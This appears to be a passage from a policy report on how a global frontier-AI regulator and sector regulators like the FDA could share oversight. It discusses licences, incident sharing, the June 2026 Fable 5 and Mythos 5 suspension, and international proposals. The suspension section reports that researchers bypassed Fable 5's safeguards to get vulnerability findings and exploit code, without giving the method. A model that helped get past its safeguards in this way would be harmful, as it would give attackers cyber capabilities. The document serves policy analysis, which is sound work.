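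On 19 November 2026 Trahan announced a further change, called "floor preemption". The federal law would override state laws that protect people less than it does, but leave more protective ones in force. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), she released a new summary but not the full text.

A federal floor would make the line between creators and users less important for the states, because they could regulate both as long as their rules were stricter. But someone would have to decide what counts as stricter. A state might demand incident reports sooner than the federal government does but require less detail, and it isn't obvious which rule protects people more.

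### Schemes with several licences

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) divided AI into layers instead of drawing a single line. In the application layer, existing courts and agencies would apply existing laws, so the FDA would keep responsibility for medical products. A new agency would license highly capable models in the layer below. Operators of the large data centres that run those models would also need licences and have to know who their customers were.

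Layers have the advantage of applying to activities, so a company such as Microsoft, which sells applications and runs data centres, would have duties in each layer where it works. The scheme still needs a definition of a "highly capable" model, and it leaves open whether to base that definition on compute or capability. Licences could also protect Microsoft from smaller competitors, although this doesn't make the division into layers a bad one.

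ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, would license some companies that build on existing models, as well as those that train them. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, proposes licences for training powerful models and for running large computing facilities. It also proposes an application licence for companies that build on an approved model in ways that significantly expand what it can do, such as connecting it to new software.

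Requiring a licence to extend a model's abilities by connecting it to other tools would address a danger that a test of the model alone would miss. A model that can only answer questions about chemistry may become more dangerous when a company connects it to robotic laboratory equipment. But thousands of companies connect models to databases and other software. If each of them needed permission, the regulator of creation would soon regulate a large part of ordinary business, including products that the FDA already reviews. If the licence covered only big increases in ability, the regulator would need a reliable way to measure them.

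### Five examples, seven tests

Five examples show how much the choice of test matters. Suppose a laboratory spends several billion dollars a year on general-purpose AI, publishes the weights of its latest model, and sells a health assistant based on it. A start-up tunes the model for radiology, and a hospital uses the laboratory's plain chatbot. Another firm, which spends $100 million a year on AI, retrains the published weights for general use.

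The table shows whether each test would treat the company as a creator for that activity. It assumes that a modifier counts only its own computing and that the radiology tuning adds no dangerous abilities.

| Test | Laboratory trains the model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Start-up tunes it for radiology with 10²² | Hospital uses the plain chatbot | Laboratory sells its own health assistant | Firm retrains the open weights with 3 × 10²⁵ |
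|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes at 10²⁵, no at 10²⁶ | No | No | Yes at 10²⁵, no at 10²⁶ | Yes at 10²⁵, no at 10²⁶ |
| Measured capability | Depends on the results | No | No | Depends on the results | Depends on the results |
| Spending above $1 billion a year | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Intended purpose | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Modification above one third | Yes, as original developer | No | No | Yes, as original developer | Yes |
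| Cheapest prevention | Yes | No | No | Yes, for flaws in the model | Yes |
| Kind of risk | Yes | No | No | Only for catastrophic risk | Yes |

Under all seven tests, the start-up and the hospital are users. This is encouraging because such organizations far outnumber frontier developers. The start-up would answer to a medical regulator for its radiology tool, and a global body would have no reason to deal with it directly.

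Classing the hospital as a user, not a creator, may still leave its chatbot without a sector regulator, because the FDA mostly doesn't regulate general chatbots and the laboratory has given this one no medical purpose. If doctors began to use it for diagnosis, the EU rules on changing a system's purpose might make the hospital a provider. In the United States, oversight would depend more on medical licensing and liability law.

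For the laboratory's training run, the tests differ mainly in their numbers. The model is at six times the EU's threshold but well below the American one. A global body that adopted the American threshold of 10²⁶ would ignore a model that the EU already treats as one of the most powerful. It could instead require notice at 10²⁵ and reserve heavier duties for larger runs or for models that do badly in evaluations. This would cover more developers, but most would only have to file a notice.

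The tests give different results for the health assistant because the laboratory is both a creator and a user. Both regulators could oversee it. The global body could examine the underlying model for catastrophic risks, while a medical regulator checked whether the assistant gave patients safe advice. If being a creator exempted the laboratory from medical rules, it would have an unfair advantage over a start-up that sold a similar product.

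The firm that retrains the open weights is the hardest to classify. It spends too little to count as a large company, but it used half as much computing power as the original laboratory, which makes it a provider under the EU's guidelines. The laboratory can't supervise the new model or recall the weights it published. If retraining has made the model dangerous, the firm is the only company that can find out before release.

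The FRONTIER Act would not cover the firm, because even the combined computing is only 9 × 10²⁵. If the original run had used 8 × 10²⁵ instead of 6 × 10²⁵, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the firm's duties would depend on whether it had to count computing that the laboratory had paid for.

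## How would a global body and sector regulators work together?

Most companies would deal with either the global body or a sector regulator, but the two would depend on each other. The FDA can't judge a triage tool well if it knows nothing about the model inside it. The global body might not learn that a model had started giving patients misleading information unless a medical regulator reported it.

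No global regulator for frontier AI exists yet, so the best evidence comes from other fields where regulators divide the work, and from the sudden withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026.

### What integrators and their regulators need to know

The start-up with the triage tool needs to know which version of the underlying model it is using, when that version will change and how long the developer will keep it running. It also needs to know where the model did badly in tests, for example with certain languages or age groups. It doesn't need to know how well the model can design a pathogen, and sending that information to thousands of companies would be dangerous. The FDA needs the same facts, plus a way to check them.

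*To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler, 2022) argues that developers should give a copy of the model to any company that uses it for a high-risk purpose, such as medicine or hiring. A company that accesses a model over the internet can't examine its workings and usually pays for each use, which discourages thorough testing. With its own copy, the company could test the model as much as it liked, and the law could hold it fully responsible for the product.

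Engler conceded that this would probably make misuse slightly worse. For a frontier model, the harm could be much greater, because every copy is another target for thieves. If 500 medical companies each had a 1% chance per year of having their copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be over 99%. A global body trying to keep dangerous weights secure could hardly accept that risk.

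The FDA can already examine a supplier's secrets without revealing them to the supplier's customers. The FDA's *Device Master Files* explains how a supplier sends the agency confidential details of, say, an alloy or a sterilisation process. The supplier then gives each customer a letter authorising the FDA to consult the file, and the customer includes the letter in its own application, so one file can support many products. The FDA can read the file and may inspect the supplier's factory, but the customer does not see the file.

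A language model could plausibly fit this system, because the federal regulation on premarket approval, which Lexaris reproduces, allows a master file to describe a "component" used in making a device. The file that the FDA suggested in its August discussion paper would work similarly.

The FDA tells suppliers to notify customers before changing a product, which would help the start-up prepare for model updates. Once the FDA has approved a customer's product, the supplier can't withdraw permission to use the file. But this rule only keeps the information in the file available, so the developer could still switch off the model.

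Master files have other weaknesses. They are voluntary, and the FDA sets no specific requirements for their content. If a file is incomplete or inaccurate, the customer's application may suffer, and the customer can't read the file to find out why. Suppose the file shows that a model often misunderstands descriptions of chest pain in Spanish. The FDA could demand more tests in Spanish, but the start-up would have built a safer tool if it had known about the problem from the beginning. Developers should therefore tell integrators directly about known faults and use master files for real secrets.

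A global body could keep one file on each frontier model and show each sector regulator the parts relevant to its field. Regulators already share some secrets across borders. The FDA, for example, has certified to the European Commission's department for industry that it can legally protect confidential information the department sends it and will not publish it without authorisation. A global body would need similar promises from dozens of agencies, and developers would worry about how the least careful agency would handle their information.

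### When several sectors see the same fault

Suppose an update makes a model more likely to overlook the word "not" in long documents. A hospital's tool built on the model misses a warning not to give a patient aspirin, a bank's tool misreads the terms of a loan, and an airline's tool gets a maintenance instruction wrong. Each regulator sees an odd mistake in its own field.

Suppose also that ten regulators each normally receive two reports of such mistakes a month, and that the update doubles this to four. A regulator that expects two reports will receive four or more by chance in about 14% of months, so four reports give it little reason to suspect the model. Someone who could see all the reports would count 40 instead of 20, and a count that high would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 months. This assumes that the reports are independent and that the regulators count the same kind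 of mistake. Pooling the reports also works only if each one names the model and its version, which a hospital may not know.

Civil aviation has a routine for passing on reports of this kind. One state certifies an aircraft's design, and another may oversee the airline that flies it. Under ICAO's standards, airlines tell the designer about significant faults in large aircraft. The state that certified the design then notifies the states where the aircraft are registered of any compulsory repairs or restrictions, and each airline's regulator checks that the airline complies. So if an airline in Brazil finds a cracked part, airlines in Japan may have to inspect their aircraft too.

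This is harder for AI because a model can change without its users noticing, whereas every aircraft has a serial number and a maintenance log, though a developer can repair a model much faster than airlines can repair a fleet. ICAO does not certify aircraft or run the investigations itself, so aviation offers less guidance for a global body that would test models.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

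On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order covered the company's own foreign employees and did not explain the security concern in detail.

Anthropic had released both products three days earlier. They used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both products off for everyone.

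The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the discovery, but in *Who pulls the plug*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote that the company's technical defence might well be correct, though it was hard to reconcile with the company's marketing.

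The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had added a filter that it said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's testing centre reviewed the safeguards first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. The public regained access on 1 July.

Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, while foreign ones waited much longer, so the suspension did not last 18 days for everyone. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received access only in September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The order made negotiations that ENISA and Anthropic had already begun harder.

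### What happened to the models' users

Few effects of the pause on particular organisations have been documented. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an Estonian report, says that existing Fable 5 sessions ended in an error and new ones switched to another Claude model. It also quotes a British minister as saying that the pause had affected customers in the United States and Britain. According to ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a reviewer lost a promising software workflow because older Claude models were much less accurate at it.

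The order also affected public agencies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported disruption at the National Security Agency. ENISA, which had been invited to join Anthropic's cyber-defence programme, learned that it could no longer have access. According to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*, some of the programme's roughly 200 members kept access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, but did not know at first whether the order covered it.

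Some reports made broader claims. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* described disruption to thousands of businesses, but relied partly on an executive's general warning about depending on one supplier. It also reported that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. According to a log published by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Fable 5 was still answering him more than four and a half hours after the order arrived. CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quoted a warning about hospitals, energy providers and banks, which is not evidence that any of them were harmed.

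This case is probably a poor guide to how bad a withdrawal could be. The model had been available for three days, so few organisations can have built anything important on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. The effects would be much worse if a government stopped a model that hundreds of approved medical products had used for two years.

Export controls were also a poor tool for the job, because officials designed them for goods, software and technical information that cross borders. Reddie (2026) pointed out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of a frontier model can stay in the United States while people everywhere use the model through the cloud or other companies' products. Even if Anthropic had managed to exclude only foreign nationals, an American hospital with foreign doctors could have had trouble. The law firm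 Greenberg Traurig told companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to consider whether they needed controls to check the nationality of AI users.

The European Commission examined the effects on European users and said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. A global body would have less reason to sort users by nationality, since a dangerous flaw is no less dangerous when the user is American, but it would still need a better way to stop a model.

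### Planning a withdrawal

| | June 2026 | A planned withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Anthropic said it received only verbal evidence at first | The developer and affected regulators see the evidence in confidence |
| **Scope** | All foreign nationals, and in practice everyone | The versions and uses that create the danger |
| **Notice** | A few hours | None in an emergency, otherwise enough time to switch |
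| **Substitute** | Another model, whether or not customers had tested it | A model that each product's maker has already tested |
| **Return** | Access resumed the day after the controls ended | Makers of high-risk products retest them first |

If a model had to be withdrawn, regulators would first need to know which products use it. A developer knows its direct customers, but it may not know about a hospital whose supplier buys the model through another company. If sector regulators recorded the model and version in every approved product, they could quickly find the affected products.

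They would also need a way to judge how serious a flaw is. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure.

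But the scale measures only the danger of leaving the model on. Suppose the flaw would cause 0.1 serious injuries a day through a triage tool, while removing the tool would cause two a day until its maker could switch to a tested substitute. The tool should keep running during the switch, even if the developer has to close its public chatbot at once. The answer would change if attackers could exploit the flaw through the tool. Medical regulators could estimate the harm from losing the tool, while the global body would know more about the flaw.

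Aviation authorities already adjust their orders to the danger. An airworthiness directive states which aircraft are affected, what the airline must do and how soon. It may require a repair before the next flight or allow many months to replace a part.

Bringing a model back also needs care. Anthropic's new filter flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding, and the system sent blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notified users. In a medical product, though, a similar change could have a different model answer some of the patients' questions, and the maker would have to test that arrangement too.

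### How finance deals with critical suppliers

Financial regulators have gone furthest in preparing for the loss of a technology supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires most financial companies to have exit strategies for suppliers that support critical functions. It also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate critical suppliers and oversee them directly. One authority takes the lead for each supplier and can demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations. In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers, including cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

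The British rules, also in force since January 2025, require critical suppliers to report serious incidents to the regulators and to the financial companies they serve. Suppliers must also plan for an orderly end to their services, including how to help customers move elsewhere. An FDA with similar powers could ask a developer how it would keep medical products running if it retired a model they rely on.

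Neither set of rules would have kept Fable 5 available, because a British or European regulator can't overrule an American security order. The rules also don't make banking authorities responsible for checking whether a model could help terrorists make a weapon. If the EU supervisors' recommendations fail, national authorities can, as a last resort, tell banks to stop using the supplier, but that hurts the banks too.

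If medicine, energy and transport each copied the financial rules, one developer could have a dozen overseers asking similar questions. A single lead overseer, as in European finance, could avoid this, but it would have to serve all the sectors. For a developer with customers worldwide, such an overseer would be close to a global body.

### When one regulator says yes and the other says no

The global body could clear a model and the FDA could refuse a product built on it without either being wrong. The global body would be judging whether the model poses an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, and the FDA whether the product is good enough at, say, detecting sepsis.

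Nuclear medicine in the United States works this way. Before a hospital gives a patient a radioactive drug, it normally needs both an FDA-approved drug and a licence to use radioactive material, issued by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or by a state that has taken over its role. The NRC's policy is not to intervene in doctors' medical judgments unless radiation safety requires it. The two agencies have had an agreement to share information since 1993.

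The comparison fails in two ways. First, the NRC and the states license the hospital, whereas a global body would deal with the developer and might never have contact with a hospital. Second, if the FDA and the NRC disagree about who is responsible, Congress or a court can settle the matter. No court or legislature has authority over both the FDA and a global body, so a treaty would have to specify who decides.

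The regulators' decisions are harder to reconcile when the FDA has accepted a product and the global body then blocks its model. Suppose the model in a sepsis tool turns out to be very good at helping people make pathogens. The FDA may have solid evidence that the tool saves lives, while the global body has equally solid evidence that the model is dangerous. Letting either regulator stop the product would be simple, but patients would then lose a useful tool because of a capability it never uses.

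The global body could instead grant an exemption that lets the developer keep a separate copy running for approved medical products, with filters that reject anything except clinical data. The FDA would explain who would suffer without the tool, and the global body would decide whether the copy was secure enough. It seems right for the global body to make the final decision about the model, because anyone who stole the copy could use it for anything.

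The worst conflicts arise when regulators disagree about the same question. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within a day, and the EU followed. The United States, which had certified the design, grounded it a day after the EU. American regulators let it fly again in November 2020 and European ones in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

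The case is a reason not to make sector regulators accept a global body's clearance as proof of safety, because the authority that approved something may be slow to admit a mistake. But China could protect its passengers by grounding the aircraft, whereas refusing to approve AI products gives little protection from a dangerous model that people use abroad.

### Duplicated tests, gaps and scarce experts

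Critics could reasonably object that two layers of regulators would repeat each other's work. National testing already involves many organisations. Anthropic says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that Executive Order 14409 also spreads the work among several agencies.

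Some overlap between regulators' tests is useful. If two regulators each catch 80% of dangerous models, and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 96%. If each also wrongly rejects 5% of safe models, together they reject almost 10%. But if both run the same test, the second run adds costs and finds nothing new. Regulators could therefore share one set of basic results, and each could add tests for the risks in its own field. The AI Now Institute suggests that a new AI agency might need the power to exchange confidential information with other enforcement agencies, partly to avoid duplicate investigations.

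Gaps between regulators are probably more dangerous than duplication, because nobody complains when a test isn't run. In 2011, radiation detectors at US border crossings picked up two people who had had heart scans months before. The equipment that produced the drug for their scans had let radioactive strontium into it. The FDA and the radiation authorities both had responsibilities for such scans, but the problem was discovered by accident.

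The model that overlooks the word "not" could fall into a similar gap. A global body might consider the fault too minor to act on, and the FDA has no power to make the developer fix it. One remedy is to make whichever regulator first receives a report responsible for it until another accepts it in writing. The global body could also have a duty to pass on every serious fault in a frontier model, even one unrelated to catastrophic risk. This would require more staff, but far fewer than investigating every faulty product.

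Both kinds of regulator would want to hire people who understand frontier models, and companies can pay them much more. A global body might recruit the FDA's best AI specialists, but the FDA would need fewer specialists if it didn't have to examine every general-purpose model itself. Regulators could also lend each other staff and share testing facilities.

Experts can do little without access to the models. Business Standard reported that ENISA would not get Mythos 5.1, the next version, and that the British institute had not received it either. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models, technical staff to work alongside the evaluators, and computing power for their tests. This would ease the shortage but make the evaluators depend on the company they were testing. A global body could avoid some of this dependence if it had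 its own computing budget and its members legally required developers to give it access.

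## Which governments and companies back such a body in 2026, and which do not?

Many governments and several leading developers now support some form of international oversight of frontier AI. They mostly want common tests, shared incident reports and, in some cases, a new institution. Few have said that this institution should be able to stop a company from training or releasing a model. Most plans would leave that decision to national governments or the developers.

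### The September call and the Paris Call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. They wanted to explore a new institution. They also wanted developers to test models before release and give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Hindustan Times noted that the call did not make testing compulsory or specify the capability thresholds at which states would meet.

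The 22 original signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. By late November the total had risen to 32 states and the Commission, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained his support by saying that effective safeguards require international cooperation because the risks cross borders, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*.

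Britain, France, Japan, India, the United States and China were missing from the first list, but not all of them are opponents. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France held his own meeting, which Burnham and the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, joined.

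The meeting produced the Paris Call, which both governments and companies signed. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the commitments. Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, let independent experts evaluate the models, and build in ways to interrupt them. Governments promised to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. The signatories also agreed to collect non-sensitive evaluation results in a public repository and to consider a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

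Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed. But Macron's office gave no timetable and mentioned no sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Takaichi also stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, which suggests she wanted technical cooperation more than uniform rules.

The signatories agreed that each party should take on responsibilities that suit its role. This is consistent with the proposed division of labour between a global body and sector regulators, but doesn't commit anyone to it.

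### The UN's panel, dialogue and summit

The UN General Assembly set up two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, and governments meet regularly to discuss AI at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both resemble what the UN's advisory body recommended in 2024, and neither can give orders to a company.

The dialogue first took place in July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined an international discussion of AI before (UA.News, *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*). He also cited the panel's first report, which found that safeguards were falling behind capabilities (Radio Generation, *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*). The panel needs access to people who know the newest models, so in September Guterres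 invited experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to contribute to its work (elbalad.news).

On 23 November Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked UN members to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models.

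Countries would use the framework to build their own safety institutions, HeadTopics reported. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said before the summit that it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. An independent evaluator could therefore warn that a model was dangerous, but a government would have to act on the warning. The summit's organisers left military uses off the agenda and planned no negotiated agreement.

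Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so meeting his deadline will fall to someone else. He said he would advise his successor to make it a priority.

Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, has proposed a stronger body, an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It would be modelled on the IAEA, which helps countries with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for their accepting limits on weapons. Countries that want help with AI would have a reason to join, but the United States and China, where the most important developers are based, need that help less than any others do.

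### Washington, Beijing and Brussels

The US government has opposed global regulation since at least September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science and technology office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A year later President Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

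The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation. An auditor might persuade a company to delay a model, but the government couldn't use the accord to force a delay.

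Federal officials have other powers. In June, export controls led Anthropic to switch off two models. Officials could also use the safety tests under Executive Order 14409 to informally pressure a developer. American opposition to a global body is therefore partly a preference for keeping such decisions in Washington.

The United States still takes part in talks. Its Treasury secretary attended the Paris meeting, and the UN expected a senior American diplomat in Bridgetown. American and Chinese economic officials also discussed a way to communicate about AI, and the United States then announced on 25 September that the two countries would have a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue.

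A channel for warnings could be useful in an emergency. If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into Chinese computers, the US government could explain that it was an accident before China treated it as an attack. But the channel wouldn't limit what either country builds. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, thought the two countries might agree on cybersecurity standards but expected little beyond that, because they still had to protect themselves from each other (Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body*).

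In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and his government suggested Shanghai for its headquarters. Li warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. China presented the organisation largely as a way to share the technology with developing countries and coordinate rules, which is very different from letting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

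It could still matter to a global regulator, because developing countries may prefer an organisation that offers them technology to one that mainly offers them tests. That could lead to the rival institutions that Klein and Patrick warned about.

The European Commission signed the September call, although it already has more formal power over frontier models than any of the proposed bodies would. Under the AI Act, it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the EU market. Europeans who think the Act is sufficient therefore have a reasonable argument for products sold in Europe, but a weaker one for models that American developers are still testing.

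### OpenAI's American-led forum

OpenAI has called for an international organisation since 2023. That year it suggested that developers could also agree, with the backing of a new organisation, to limit how much frontier capabilities grew each year. Its 2026 plans are more specific about who would lead.

In May Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company would support an American-led body with China as a member. The body could resemble the IAEA, and governments could build it by linking the US Commerce Department's testing centre with AI safety institutes in other countries. This would be quicker than founding a new agency, because several of the institutes already employ people who test frontier models. Fox Business noted that it was unclear whether the Trump administration would accept Chinese participation.

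Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further in a June post with the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that the international body should make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Anthropic had made a similar statement the week before.

In the *Financial Times* in July, Altman described an American-led forum. It would set standards, impartially analyze AI's capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

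Access to technology is a stronger incentive for countries that mostly use AI than for China, the main rival that creates it. Kenya would lose a great deal if it could no longer use American models, but China would lose much less because it has its own frontier developers.

In September OpenAI asked the US government to work with other countries on technical standards for frontier AI. These would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors (*OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026)). OpenAI said it would push for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, and would meanwhile work with other laboratories on voluntary standards.

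OpenAI is more cautious about giving a regulator power over individual models. In its June proposals for federal law, it wanted the Commerce Department's centre to evaluate the most capable models whether or not developers agreed. But the centre would only recommend remedies and was "not to approve or block deployments", according to *OpenAI Offers a New Policy Blueprint*. It is unclear what would happen if the centre found a model too dangerous to release.

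OpenAI can consistently want an international organisation that could help slow all frontier AI development and a national one that couldn't stop a single model, if the testers supply evidence and governments make the decisions. It would then need to say which governments decide, and by what vote. If an agreement to slow down required American consent, for example, the US government could veto it.

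OpenAI sees its national and international proposals as stages of one plan. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) presented the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the beginnings of a national standard, which would prepare the way for an American-led global framework. The federal law would override state laws only where they dealt with the same frontier risks, leaving room for medical boards and other sector regulators. This fits OpenAI's 2023 view that an international agency should concentrate on existential risk.

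In July, employees of several rival AI laboratories asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that they did not yet ask any company to slow down. Their request is more modest than a treaty, and sensible even for people who doubt that a slowdown is necessary, because governments couldn't agree on one quickly without a way to verify it.

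### A self-regulator or a federal agency

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the AI industry and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public must belong to FINRA and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

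Much would depend on whether the AI version had all these features. If membership were voluntary, a developer that disliked a test result could leave. If no government agency supervised the body, its members could write rules that suited themselves. No global equivalent of the SEC exists to supervise an international version.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed a US federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs before airlines can use them and can ground any that prove unsafe. An agency with the same powers over AI would be another form of approval regulation. Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker, since the government would have to persuade a judge to block a model.

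Amodei's agency would be national, but he does not think national regulation is enough. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he also called for global cooperation. He wanted companies to give independent evaluators access like that of employees, so that the evaluators could check whether a developer followed its own safety practices. Such evaluators might have noticed the reported monitoring lapses at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

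Congress could model a frontier AI regulator on FINRA or the FAA and still leave the FDA and other sector regulators in charge of AI products in their own fields.

The plans differ most in who could stop a model:

| Plan | What it would create | Who could block a model? |
|---|---|---|
| September call | Possibly a new international institution | Not yet decided |
| Paris Call | Common evaluations and a public repository of results | Each developer, through its own means of interrupting the model |
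| UN framework | Shared safety measures with independent oversight | National governments |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside auditors | Each developer |
| OpenAI's forum | An American-led international body for standards and analysis | Probably governments acting together |
| Hassabis's standards body | An industry-funded regulator | The body, if it had FINRA's power over members |
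| Amodei's agency | A federal regulator | The agency, if it had the FAA's powers |

### Could it work without the United States or China?

Rivalry between the two countries makes international regulation look like little more than a "pipe dream", according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. A body that excluded both would have no direct authority over most frontier developers, so its members would have to rely on those companies' need for foreign customers to influence them.

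In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron said that accepting the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition of access to markets (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). By then, 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call.

Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year, a quarter of it in member countries that impose this condition. If the required tests and delays cost $1 billion, the developer would rather pay than lose $10 billion in sales. If members accounted for only 2% of its revenue, it would lose $800 million by leaving their markets, and might well do so. Having the EU and other large markets as members therefore matters more than the number of member countries.

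Members would also risk American retaliation, as they would with an import ban. The condition would not affect models that a developer kept for internal use.

A body without the United States and China could still agree on tests, collect incident reports and learn how to inspect a developer that cooperates. The American companies that signed the Paris Call have promised to let independent experts evaluate their models, so the body could start by holding them to that promise. But it could not stop a race between the two countries. A developer that thought its Chinese rival was about to overtake it would have a strong reason to break a promise that carries no penalty.

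### Who should pay the regulator?

A regulator that depends on a few rich companies for income may hesitate to offend them. With only five or ten frontier developers, each could pay a large share of the budget. The companies would also know more about the technology than the regulator and might offer its staff their next jobs. This is the main objection to Hassabis's proposal, although companies also help pay for the FDA's drug reviews.

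FINRA's record partly supports the worry. FINRA and its predecessor repeatedly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage and missed his fraud. But the SEC, a government agency, also missed it despite detailed warnings, so government control does not guarantee good inspections.

Without money from developers, the regulator would probably have very little. The US testing centre gets $10 million a year. If five developers had combined revenue of $200 billion, a levy of 0.1% would raise $200 million, twenty times as much. Companies would have less influence if the law fixed the levy and a government collected it, because a developer couldn't reduce its payment after a bad result. The regulator would also need a majority of board members from outside the industry and limits on how soon its staff could go to work for a developer.

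An international body could instead collect contributions from governments, but the largest contributors would gain influence, and a government could withhold its payment when it disliked a decision. A compulsory levy on companies seems better, provided they have no say in how the body spends it.

### Dependence on Washington

An American-led body would have the best access to the American companies that build many of the leading models, but it would also leave other countries dependent on decisions in Washington. In June, for example, an American order interrupted the EU cybersecurity agency's plans to use Mythos 5.

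Altman argued for his forum on the grounds that no single country should dominate the technology. Whether his plan would prevent that depends on its rules. If the US government alone could decide who had broken them, other countries would gain little protection by joining. They would be better off if suspending anyone's access required a vote of the members and American developers had to pass the same tests as everyone else.

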